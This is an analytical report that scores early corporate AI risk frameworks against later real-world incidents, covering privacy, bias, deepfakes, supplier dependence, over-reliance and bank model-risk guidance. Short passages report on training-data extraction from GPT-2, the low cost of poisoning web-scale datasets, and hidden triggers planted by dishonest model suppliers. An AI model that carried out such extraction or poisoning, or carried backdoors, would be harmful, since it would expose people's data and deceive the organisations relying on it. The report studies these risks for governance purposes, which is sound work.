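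On each row, a framework gets an anticipation score from 0 to 3:

- **0** if the risk is absent.
- **1** if the framework names the risk in general terms.
- **2** if it describes the mechanism, meaning how the harm comes about.
- **3** if it describes the mechanism and also gives a usable control.

In the row for suppliers, a framework would earn 1 for remarking that third parties may introduce AI risks. It would earn 2 for explaining that a supplier may retrain its model without notice, so that the customer's original tests no longer apply to the model in use. To earn 3, it would also have to tell the customer to demand notice of each new version and repeat the tests before using it. An auditor could check that control by comparing the dates of the notices with the dates of the tests.

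Every score above 0 needs a supporting passage that a reader can look up. The passage can use different vocabulary, so a warning about biased loan decisions counts on the bias row, even though NIST's own examples include computer-generated pictures of chief executives. But it has to identify the specific risk. Otherwise the IIA's warning that AI may cause harm and cost the organisation money would count on all fifteen rows. A control counts only if the framework connects it to the risk, so one that would have helped by chance gets no credit.

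The fifteen scores add up to a total of at most 45. Recall is the share of the rows on which a framework reached a given score:

recall at score t = (number of rows scored t or higher) / 15

A hypothetical framework that scores 3 on four rows, 1 on five rows and 0 on the remaining six has a total of (4 × 3) + (5 × 1) + (6 × 0) = 17 out of 45. It scores at least 1 on nine rows, so its recall at score 1 is 9/15, or 60%. It scores at least 2 on only four rows, so its recall at score 2 is 4/15, or 27%. Someone who quotes only one of these figures can make the framework look better or worse.

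Two more invented frameworks show why the threshold matters so much:

| Invented framework | Scores on the 15 rows | Total | Recall at score 1 | Recall at score 2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mixed | 3 on four, 1 on five, 0 on six | 17 | 60% | 27% |
| Vague | 1 on twelve, 0 on three | 12 | 80% | 0% |
| Narrow | 3 on four, 0 on eleven | 12 | 27% | 27% |

The vague framework could be a single paragraph that mentions risks such as privacy, bias, misinformation and crime without explaining any of them. Its recall at score 1 is 20 percentage points higher than the mixed framework's, although a company would get four working controls from the mixed framework and none from the vague one. The total score is not a much better guide, since it is the same for the vague and narrow frameworks. Recall at score 2 is the best single test of foresight, because a writer has to understand something about a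 risk to describe how it works. Recall at score 1 is still useful, mainly for showing which risks somebody had at least thought of.

None of these numbers penalises false alarms, so a framework that listed every danger its writers could think of would do well on recall. Precision, the share of a framework's warnings that came true, would account for false alarms, but it is hard to calculate. If a listed risk never led to an accident, the warning may have been wrong, or companies may have followed the advice, and public records seldom show which. It is simpler to keep the length of each list in mind when comparing recall.

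The method also weights every row equally, so environmental impact counts as much as help with nuclear weapons. This is crude, but any other weights would depend on the scorer's own opinions, which the outside list was meant to keep out.

### Scoring with the ending known

A scorer in 2026 knows what happened after 2019, and that knowledge is hard to set aside. The classic evidence is in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of three experiments from 1975. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some were not told the result. Others read one extra sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and for most of them that sentence was false.

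In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. For example, students who had read of a British victory gave it a 57% probability, compared with 34% among those who did not know the result. Knowing the outcome also affected which facts students considered relevant. Those who had read of a British victory gave a relevance rating of 5.8 out of 7 to a sentence about British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses, while those who did not know the result gave it 4.3.

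In the second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but the gap shrank only slightly, to 9.2 points. In the third, he asked students who knew the outcome to guess how students who did not know it had answered, and the gap was still 8.7 points. That task is very close to the scorer's, which is to judge what a group of auditors could see in 2018.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists three later attempts to repeat the experiments. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect, and the other two failed. The exact size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but the precautions are easy enough to take anyway.

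Hindsight can make an omission look careless, because the later risk now seems obvious. It can also make a vague passage look prophetic, much as the sentence about cautious officers seemed more important to students who thought the British had won. A remark in 2018 that people might misuse AI reads differently to someone who has seen a jailbreak. Scorers can guard against this by asking what a manager in 2018 would have done after reading the passage. A passage that would not have prompted any particular action deserves a 1 at most.

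Scorers will also disagree, mostly about whether a passage describes a mechanism or only names a risk. Even large, well-staffed projects have not found an easy solution. Slattery and colleagues had one reviewer code each risk and discuss it with the team where needed, and they tried to keep to the original wording instead of guessing what its writers had meant. For a separate map of more than 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to classify the documents. Its staff spot-check the results, and a systematic validation study is still under way.

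Suppose a second scorer disagrees about the mixed framework above and gives a 2 to two of the rows scored 1. The total rises only from 17 to 19, but recall at score 2 rises from 27% to 40%. Each row accounts for nearly seven percentage points of recall, so a difference of one or two rows is too small a basis for ranking frameworks.

### What would count as a good score?

There is no standard pass mark for recall, so 27% may not be as poor as it sounds. It can be compared with how often organisations name other serious risks before they occur, such as the pandemic of 2020.

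Public companies in the United States must describe the main risks to their business in an annual report called Form 10-K. By 2018, SARS, Ebola and the 2009 H1N1 flu had all occurred, and the World Health Organization had warned of worse. Yet of 2,427 reports filed that year by companies outside health care and related industries, only 509, or 21%, had a risk section containing any of 18 relevant terms, which ranged from "pandemic" and "SARS" to the broad "health concerns". The word "pandemic" appeared in 12.6% of the reports. The insurer CNO Financial Group used it more than any other company, but its two paragraphs on the subject did little more than acknowledge that a pandemic could happen, which would score 1 on the 0–3 scale.

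The companies with the most to lose were not reliably the ones that gave a warning. Three-quarters of restaurant and hotel companies used at least one of the terms, but fewer than 6% of oil companies did, and oil shares fell by almost 60% between 3 February and 23 March 2020. If companies had judged their exposure well, industries with more warnings should have had worse returns, and the correlation between the two should have been strongly negative. It was slightly positive, at 0.137. This gives no evidence that the warnings tracked the danger, though share prices are an imprecise test because a price war between Saudi Arabia and Russia was also hurting oil companies.

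Companies seem quicker to name a risk once it is widely discussed. MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks* cites a count by the research firm Arize AI, which found that 49 of the Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk in their annual reports in 2022. A later count found 281.

The 21% pandemic figure cannot serve as a target for recall, because it is the share of companies that named one risk, while recall is the share of many risks that one framework named. The frameworks' task was harder in one respect, since pandemics had happened before but nobody in 2018 had yet seen a company run on general-purpose models. It was easier in another, since the six frameworks existed only to list the risks of AI, while an oil company has dozens of dangers to describe besides disease.

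The documents in Slattery and colleagues' repository offer a closer comparison. On average they mention 8 of the 24 subdomains (33%), though some cover a single topic by choice, which lowers the average. The broadest mentions 19. All but five appeared after 2020, so most of the writers had far more information than KPMG or the IIA. One of the five early documents is a corporate report, published by the insurer Allianz in 2018. It mentions three of the seven domains, and NIST's profile mentions all seven. A mention in the repository is roughly equivalent to a score of 1, so recall of about a third at that level would be ordinary even for a document written several years later.

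### Is a risk framework a forecast at all?

A fair objection to scoring the six frameworks as forecasts is that they were written to help companies manage the AI they already had. KPMG and ISACA both deliberately limited their scope. On this view, a framework succeeded if the companies that followed it had less trouble with their loan models and fraud detectors, even if it missed the risks of later kinds of AI. An anticipation score does not measure that success.

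A company has to choose its controls before it knows what will go wrong. Every control takes money and staff time, so the choice assumes that some failures will matter more than others. McKinsey's advice to monitor high-risk models more often is worth paying for only if models are likely to become less accurate over time. An audit team that spends its year retesting a loan model has less time to find out what employees are pasting into a chatbot. If the team chose its work from a framework, what it checked depended on the framework's assumptions about the future.

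The usual definition of risk also implies that anyone who lists a risk is making at least a rough claim about the future. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Only eight of the documents that Slattery and colleagues examined define risk, but six of those eight definitions explicitly include probability or likelihood. Some of the frameworks also made explicit predictions. The IIA, for example, expected research to lead to practical uses of machines with a "theory of mind".

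The objection is partly right, because some controls work even if nobody predicted the failure. KPMG's rollback procedure would let a company restore an earlier model whatever had gone wrong with the current one, and an inventory of AI systems is useful in almost any emergency. The anticipation score counts such controls only if the framework ties them to one of the fifteen risks, so a company could follow a low-scoring framework and still be fairly well prepared. A score of 0 also doesn't always indicate a mistake, since the framework may have been written for a narrower purpose.

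## Which of the early warnings came true?

The frameworks best anticipated the risk of depending on AI suppliers. Five of the six described how a company could come to depend on AI it had not built and did not fully understand, which is now normal for companies that use language models. False and manipulated content was the risk they anticipated least well, since the IIA and McKinsey mentioned it without explaining how AI would produce it. On privacy, bias and over-reliance, the frameworks often named the right harm but were wrong about how it would arise.

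| Row | IIA | KPMG | ISACA | McKinsey | PwC | Microsoft and Harvard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Data privacy | 1 | – | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Bias and homogenisation | 2 | – | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Information integrity | 1 | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppliers and components | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Human reliance on AI | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

KPMG has no score on the first three rows because none of its 17 category headings mentions privacy, bias or false content, and a heading such as "data and model governance" gives too little detail to justify either a 0 or a 3. The Microsoft and Harvard catalogue can't score above 2 on any row because it deliberately leaves out controls. ISACA scored 0 on privacy and bias because it never described how an AI system might break privacy or fair-lending laws, but it did recommend those laws as legal guidance, so a more generous scorer could give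 it a 1 on both rows.

### Privacy

The IIA wrote that "human error is the most common cause of information privacy and security breaches", but only to introduce the mistakes people make when they design algorithms. It otherwise listed privacy only as something to consider at each stage of handling data. McKinsey Quarterly explained how a leak could happen, using the example of a patient's name left in the doctor's notes. The article scores 2 because it gives no way to check for leftover details like this, though a second scorer might accept the controls its chart lists for poorly secured personal data. PwC mentioned only that consumers want laws on how companies use their data.

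All three warnings were about companies that fail to guard the personal data they hold. A PwC leaflet for executives illustrated "new privacy threats" with 1,027 data breaches that exposed about 57.7 million records in the first ten months of 2018. Such breaches have continued, but language models added a way for data to leak without an intruder, because employees enter it themselves. In spring 2023, Korean media reported that Samsung engineers had pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT to get help with it, and that another employee had submitted a meeting recording to get minutes. Samsung restricted such tools in May. Cyberhaven, which sells software to prevent data leaks, found that 27.4% of the company data that employees put into AI tools in March 2024 was sensitive, up from 10.7% a year earlier.

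The IIA was right that people would cause the trouble, but the procedure it suggested, evaluating access policies and testing access controls, would miss a leak like Samsung's. The Samsung engineers were allowed to see the code, so an auditor could confirm that every access right was correct while staff sent the same files to an outside company. A more useful control would have been to approve one AI service, set by contract what data it may keep, and block other AI services.

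Siva Kumar and colleagues' catalogue foresaw a different leak, in which an attacker recovers private facts from a trained model. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) later showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that this worked on GPT-2, on a larger scale than anyone had shown before in a language model. They prompted the model repeatedly, picked out 1,800 outputs they suspected of repeating training text, and confirmed that 604 did so word for word. Some of these contained people's names and contact details.

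### Harmful bias

PwC gave the standard explanation of bias, that "if the data is biased, the model will be biased." One of its cases was a recruiting tool that Amazon had abandoned. Amazon had trained the tool on about ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and it learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". McKinsey Quarterly described a similar problem in sales, where a team that is better at selling to some groups can unintentionally train an AI tool to exclude the others.

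In both cases the fault lay in the training labels, the answers that developers train a model to reproduce. If a company's past choices favoured men, a model that imitates those choices will favour men too. The company owns the records, so it can inspect them, correct them or leave some out.

A language model that screens CVs may not have been trained on the employer's hiring records. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that match CVs to job descriptions by converting the text into numbers. They put names associated with different groups on otherwise identical CVs. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests, and names associated with women in only 11%.

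A larger experiment had a different result for women. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had language models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these gaps could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. The two experiments used different kinds of model, so they don't contradict each other, but together they show that an employer can't predict the direction of a model's bias from the Amazon case.

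The early explanation was therefore right in general, since language models do absorb patterns from human writing, but it was wrong about where a company would find the source of the bias. The bias may come from billions of words that the employer did not choose, or from the developer's later training, and the employer's auditors cannot inspect either.

PwC's control holds up better than its explanation because a company that has chosen a definition of fairness can swap the names on a few hundred CVs and compare the scores without seeing any training data. McKinsey also scores 3 because it explained how under-representing some groups leads to biased results and recommended regularly analysing performance to detect bias. The IIA scores 2 because, although it explained how developers' biases enter an algorithm, its procedure of comparing intended and actual results would not reliably find them.

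None of the passages that earned points covers the other half of this row, the risk of outputs that are too alike. A thousand employers who rent the same screening model may all reject the same candidate, who might have done well with some of them if each had built its own tool, even a flawed one.

### False and manipulated content

McKinsey Quarterly's list of the most visible harms from AI includes "manipulation of political systems" but doesn't explain how it would happen. The IIA reported Facebook's testimony that Russian-backed advertisements had reached as many as 126 million Americans before and during the 2016 election. It also noted that Facebook and Google had posted false information about the October 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas. But people had made that content, while algorithms determined who saw it, and the IIA's corrective measures were for a company that runs such a platform.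 Both frameworks score 1.

Neither framework included a warning that an ordinary company could be targeted with deepfakes, which are computer-generated imitations of real people. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million) after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. A platform's advertising rules would not have prevented this, but a rule that staff must confirm large payments by calling a known number might have.

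The political version of the risk has also grown, but it is more complicated than "false material produced at scale". OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian campaign and an Iranian one whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there.

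OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported. The scale has six levels and measures how far a campaign spreads. None of the campaigns in OpenAI's first report of this kind, from May 2024, was rated above Category 2, according to The Decoder.

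AI wrote little of what the Russian centre published. Bot Mutiny noted that the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published material seemed to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. The operators did use ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian campaign's AI-written social media comments fit the idea of mass production much better, but they seem to have drawn little attention.

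OpenAI can see only how accounts use its own models, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that operators may use different companies' models at different stages, so some of the material could have come from another model. Still, the Russian case looks rather like the IIA's Facebook case, with better software for routine work. The IIA was right that a propaganda campaign needs false identities and a way to reach readers, and language models have made both easier to maintain.

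### Dependence on suppliers

ISACA warned that outsourcing would leave understanding of a company's AI "dispersed—and, over time, perhaps even lost—across tiers of AI providers". This is the best forecast in the ISACA paper. It scores 2 because the proposed remedy, documenting architectural practices so that teams can follow each other's work, would not tell a customer what is inside a supplier's model.

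Three other frameworks also offered a usable control:

- **The IIA** quoted the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, on AI suppliers that perform critical functions for banks without any regulator supervising them. It also cited US guidance on medical devices that recommends auditing how an outside developer designed and built its software.
- **McKinsey** warned that software vendors add AI features "often with little fanfare", so a company can be using AI without having bought any. One of its banks used the same governance rules to evaluate and monitor outside tools as it did for its own models.
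- **KPMG** proposed its "learning owner" as an answer to disputes over what a supplier's system had learned from a company's data.

Siva Kumar and colleagues' description of dishonest suppliers and hidden triggers in models scores a 2. PwC's advice to take the "vendor ecosystem" into account scores a 1.

The forecast came true, but the market is structured differently. ISACA imagined several layers of contractors who each knew part of a custom-built system. Companies now often pay to use the same few models, directly or inside other software. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of what businesses spent on access to language models. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which ranked first, but spending is so concentrated that the exact shares hardly affect the conclusion.

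In both cases the customer lacks understanding, but ISACA's remedy assumed that each supplier could document its own part. A model maker can document how it trained and tested a model, but it can't fully explain why the model gives a particular answer. Makers also withhold much of what they do know. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored leading developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

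This undermines the IIA's otherwise good control. A hospital might persuade the maker of a specialised scanner to open its development records, but a medium-sized insurer that pays a few thousand dollars a month for a language model is unlikely to get its auditors into OpenAI. The insurer can still test the model on its own tasks, keep a second supplier ready and insist on notice before the model changes.

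ISACA mentioned lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a supplier, as a risk of the cloud services behind AI, but none of the passages that earned points describes the risk that one fault could affect many companies because they depend on the same model. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, whose 2017 report the IIA had quoted on unsupervised suppliers, named this shared dependence as a risk to the financial system.

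### People who trust the system too much

McKinsey Quarterly warned of accidents if operators "don't recognize when systems should be overruled", or react too slowly because their attention is elsewhere. Its examples were vehicles, factories and heavy machinery. KPMG warned that once AI ran a process, companies could lose the staff who were still able to check the results. Both frameworks score 2.

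The IIA asked whether people could "make meaning" of AI outputs, and advised auditors to review both the outputs and the conclusions staff drew from them. It also listed the risk that people would refuse to use AI. It gets a 1 because it never explained why people might believe a wrong answer.

Distraction turned out to be only part of the problem. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One task was a business case on which GPT-4 tended to give a plausible wrong answer, because the spreadsheet had to be read together with interview notes. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also received training in how to use it. The consultants who used GPT-4 were paying attention, but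 they did too little to check its well-written answer.

That result also weakens the case for a control in McKinsey's article, which describes a bank that required a loan officer or relationship manager to look at certain recommendations before they reached the customer. This works if the officer has information the model wasn't given, such as a recent death in the customer's family, but less well if the officer mainly reads the model's explanation and finds it convincing.

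McKinsey named a second, slower form of over-reliance, "the atrophy of skills", and gave the diagnostic skills of medical staff as an example, but put the subject outside its scope. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied almost exactly this case at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. The AI was a narrow image detector, so McKinsey could have included this risk in 2019 without knowing anything about language models.

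NIST's definition of this row includes emotional attachment to AI. No passage that earned points mentions it, perhaps because people were unlikely to become attached to systems such as fraud detectors.

### Two surveys with a deadline

Most of the warnings in the frameworks have no date, but two separate surveys from the same period asked about the next five years. Their results don't count toward the scores above.

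ISACA's *Only 4 in 10 Tech Professionals Confident in Security* (2018) reports a survey of 5,847 members in the first quarter of 2018. The members named social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access), manipulated media and data poisoning as the malicious uses of AI that posed the greatest threat within five years, or by early 2023.

The first two had happened by then, though on a small scale. In 2019, fraudsters used an imitation of a chief executive's voice to take about €220,000 from a British energy company. In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. The Arup fraud came about a year after the deadline. More recent scams are more automated. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia and used a chatbot for part of the conversation.

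The prediction about data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, is harder to judge. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could have corrupted 0.01% of a widely used image collection for $60. Well-documented losses from such attacks are much rarer than losses from impersonation. The other two predictions came true by the deadline, and this one was right about what attackers could do.

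ISACA published these results in September 2018. Its white paper on auditing AI, from the same year, mentions neither social engineering nor manipulated media. ISACA could have avoided this omission, since its own members had identified both threats.

For its 2019 predictions, PwC asked 1,001 American executives which of several scenarios they saw as a real threat over the next five years. Across six industries, the share who chose their industry's most feared scenario ranged from 39% to 51%.

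| Threat within five years | Position at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| New privacy threats | Happened: Samsung's leaks, and a temporary ban on ChatGPT by Italy's privacy regulator |
| New cyberthreats | Happened in part: voice fraud, but few large attacks that clearly depended on AI |
| New legal liabilities and reputational risk | Happened: a New York court fined lawyers $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented |
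| AI too complex to understand or control | Happened for understanding; too vague to judge for control |
| Unable to meet demand for AI skills | Unclear: rented models reduced the need for some specialists and raised it for others |
| US falling behind other countries in AI innovation | Did not happen: the strongest language models were American |

Two of the six warnings clearly came true and two partly did. That is a respectable record, although some of the warnings were broad. Almost any incident involving personal data and AI would count as a "new privacy threat". The survey was less accurate about adoption. One in five executives said their companies would deploy AI across the whole business in 2019, yet McKinsey Quarterly wrote that April that widespread business use was still in its infancy. In September 2023, the US Census Bureau found that fewer than 4% of American businesses were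 using AI to produce goods or services, though its count includes many very small firms.

### Warnings that failed or could not fail

The IIA's fear that customers or other stakeholders would "not accept or adopt" a company's AI was mostly wrong. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI said it had 100 million weekly users. Many employees adopted such tools before their employers had approved them, so companies had more trouble restraining use than encouraging it. The warning was more accurate about customer service. In a survey published by the research firm Gartner in 2024, 64% of customers said they would prefer companies not to use AI for this purpose.

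The IIA also expected AI to reduce errors by replacing human actions with "perfectly repeatable machine actions". That description fits a fixed scoring formula, but a language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. An auditor who expected perfect repeatability might test a question once and wrongly assume the answer would stay the same.

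PwC's hope for "self-aware" systems that correct their own unethical decisions was riskier for its readers, because it gave executives who believed it a reason to spend less on outside checks, which would have been a mistake. Part of the forecast has come true, since language models can criticise a draft and fix some of their own mistakes. But the models in the 2025 hiring experiment still gave different scores to equally qualified candidates, even though they had been through their makers' safety training.

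Other warnings were so vague that they could hardly have proved wrong. McKinsey Quarterly was most concerned about consequences "not yet known or experienced", a category that fits any later surprise. The IIA warned that AI investments might not bring an acceptable return, but didn't specify a rate or a period. PwC said AI might increase inequality, without choosing a measure or a date. McKinsey's remark about vendors quietly adding AI to their software is much easier to test. A company can list the software it uses, ask the vendors which products contain AI, and count those it didn't know about.

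## Did they foresee models without a fixed task?

The frameworks mostly did not foresee models without a fixed task. Seven of the fifteen rows on the yardstick concern what a general-purpose model can produce on request and what it costs to run. The frameworks scored above 0 on only one of the seven, intellectual property. These gaps all arose because the early controls relied on the assumption that someone could write down in advance what an AI system was for, so that auditors could test it against that description.

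### Testing against an intended use

In its third paper, the IIA told auditors to consider whether an organisation had tested its AI to ensure that results "reflect the original objective". It also suggested borrowing stress tests from banking, in which a bank works out how its loans would perform in an extreme scenario such as a deep recession. Both methods need an objective specific enough to compare with a result. In its first paper, the IIA had quoted IBM, which said its own AI applications "assist people with well-defined tasks".

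KPMG's testing controls were more detailed. They included "well-defined requirements", lists of acceptable outcomes and fixed test scripts, which list inputs and the expected result for each. All three suit the bank's loan-scoring model. The requirement is to refuse any applicant whose estimated probability of default exceeds 5%. The acceptable outcomes are to approve, refuse or refer the case to an underwriter. A script might include an applicant with a low income and heavy debts, with refusal as the expected result. Running such a script once is enough only if the same input always gives the same result, as the IIA's phrase "perfectly repeatable machine actions" implies.

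Of the six frameworks, ISACA's came closest to predicting general-purpose AI. In its conclusion, ISACA expected the technology to evolve "until machines act like human beings for all conceivable functions", but it did not say what this would mean for auditors. Its test was still whether an AI decision suited the inputs and the use case. An auditor cannot apply that test to a general-purpose machine until someone has chosen a use case, and the next user may choose a different one.

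Siva Kumar and colleagues described a system performing a task its maker never intended, but they classified this as an attack. The attacker would have to craft a special input to make an image classifier, for example, do something else. A language model can take on new tasks without being attacked, and companies pay for it mainly because of this flexibility.

### How bank regulators defined a model

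US bank regulators had worked out the idea of intended use in more detail than any of the six frameworks. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued guidance on the risks of using models. The Federal Reserve published it as SR 11-7, and the OCC published it as OCC 2011-12, the version ISACA recommended to auditors.

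The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) sets out roughly this procedure:

1. The developers write a clear statement of the model's purpose.
2. They test whether the model is accurate, robust and stable, and work out its limitations.
3. People with no stake in the result examine the design and compare the model's outputs with what actually happened.
4. If the errors consistently exceed limits the bank set beforehand, the bank adjusts or rebuilds the model.
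5. The bank reviews each model at least once a year, and checks that any use beyond the original scope is valid.

Suppose the loan model predicts that 400 of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, and the bank has decided to investigate if more than 500 do. If 650 default, the model has failed, regardless of its developers' opinion. Few controls in the six frameworks are as clear as this one. It works because the bank eventually learns whether each borrower defaulted and can compare the results with the prediction. When a model writes a refusal letter or summarizes a contract, there is no such outcome to check its work against.

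The Federal Reserve defined a model as a method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could be partly or wholly qualitative, such as an expert's opinion, but the output had to be quantitative. On a natural reading, this excludes a language model that drafts letters for a bank. Someone could argue that the model qualifies because it calculates a probability for each possible next word, but the bank uses the letter and never sees the probabilities. The same model would fit the definition much better if the bank asked it to rate each applicant from 0 to 100, so whether the guidance covered it could depend on what an employee typed.

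A footnote told banks to apply a rigorous control process to qualitative methods too, but didn't describe one. The model specialists that ISACA's advice relied on therefore had guidance only for models that produce numbers, a weakness in the advice that nobody would have noticed in 2018.

### The guidance since April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued the same day, withdrew OCC 2011-12, a handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The third federal bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, joined them in the new guidance.

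The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still defines a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, but the method must now be "complex", which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. Developers generally still begin with a statement of purpose, and the regulators still warn that using a model beyond its purpose adds risk. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

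A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, including language models, from the guidance and describes them as "novel and rapidly evolving". Older kinds of AI are still covered. The regulators told banks to rely on their general risk management for anything the guidance leaves out. They also planned to request information "in the near future" about banks' use of generative AI. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy Charles River Associates, still described that request as planned on 9 July.

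Four days before the exclusion, Xiao (2026) reported in *Model risk in the age of generative AI* that banks were racing to understand the risks of "multi-purpose bots". *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complained that bankers would have to sort out many of their concerns about AI for themselves. The complaint is reasonable, but there was also a case for the exclusion. If regulators had added language models to the old procedure, banks might have produced long validation reports comparing letters written by the models with outcomes that did not exist.

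On 4 November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a separate framework for bank examiners. Following a presidential executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence, so the term covers even an ordinary chatbot. The framework is mainly for generative AI and agents, and it begins with "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use".

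Intended use has therefore survived, but the emphasis has shifted to which actions a system may execute, which is the subject of the OCC's heading on purpose. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank may record what a system is and is not designed to do, who may use it, which data it may read, and when a person must review its work. For the language model in the lending office, the record could state that it may read loan applications and draft letters, but may not send the letters or open medical files. An auditor can check these limits in the access settings without predicting what the model will write, but cannot use them to judge whether the letters are accurate.

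The OCC also advises examiners to consider the possible consequences of a failure before the sophistication of the technology. A simple program that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This ranks systems better than the IIA's scale of resemblance to a human mind. But as Morrison Foerster noted, the framework creates no enforceable requirements. At the end of 2026, American banks still had no binding federal standard for validating language models that was as detailed as the old, nonbinding procedure for loan models.

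### A 2018 test plan for a language model

To see what happens to the early controls in practice, suppose an airline built its first customer-service chatbot in 2018. The designers listed 200 questions and wrote an approved answer to each. The software tried to match each customer's message to a listed question, then displayed the approved answer, or an apology if it found no match. The test plan had 600 scripts, covering three wordings of each question, and the chatbot had to choose the right answer in at least 98% of them.

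This was a strong test, even though customers could type anything, because the chatbot could only reply with one of 200 answers that the airline had already approved. It might give the wrong answer to a message that nobody had tried, but it could not offer a discount that the airline hadn't approved.

Now suppose the airline replaces the software with a language model, gives it the company's policies to read, and keeps the test plan.

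In 2018, an airline's model had to answer 200 particular questions. The new requirement is to help customers with their flights, which does not settle whether the model should draft a complaint to the aviation regulator, compare a rival's fares or tell a passenger whether it is safe to fly with a blood clot. The airline can forbid subjects unrelated to flying, but the blood clot question is about flying. Customers will also ask for things that the airline's staff did not anticipate when they wrote the rules.

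A tester could once check whether a reply was acceptable by comparing it with the stored text. A correct reply from the language model can be worded in thousands of ways, and an incorrect one may differ from it by a single word, so somebody has to read and judge each reply. Two testers may disagree about a reply that states the refund rule correctly but omits an exception. The airline could have another language model judge the replies, which is much cheaper, but it must then test that model too.

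A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible 20-word messages. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. A loan-scoring model that uses a weighted formula also has more possible inputs than anyone could test, but the formula lets the bank reason about the untested ones. If the weight on debt is positive, for example, more debt always raises the estimated risk. Nobody has a comparable rule for a language model. It may explain a refund policy correctly to a customer who asks plainly, then get it wrong for a customer who first mentions a death in the family.

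**The single run.** A language model's partly random choice of words makes a single test unreliable. Suppose that, at one point in a reply about refunds, "cannot" has a probability of 98% and "can" has 2%. The script will pass 98 times out of 100, yet one customer in 50 will receive the opposite of the policy. If an error has probability q in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

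1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the error occurs in 2% of runs (q = 0.02), the airline needs to run a script 149 times to have a 95% chance of catching it. Doing this for all 600 scripts takes 89,400 runs. If the error occurs once in 10,000 replies, a single script needs about 30,000 runs, yet an airline that handles 200,000 such conversations a month would still make the error about 20 times a month.

The airline can reduce the variation by setting the model to always choose the most probable word. Repeated runs then become much more alike, which makes faults easier to reproduce and investigate. But this setting doesn't reduce the variation between different wordings of the same question, and if the most probable answer to one wording is wrong, every customer who uses that wording is likely to receive it.

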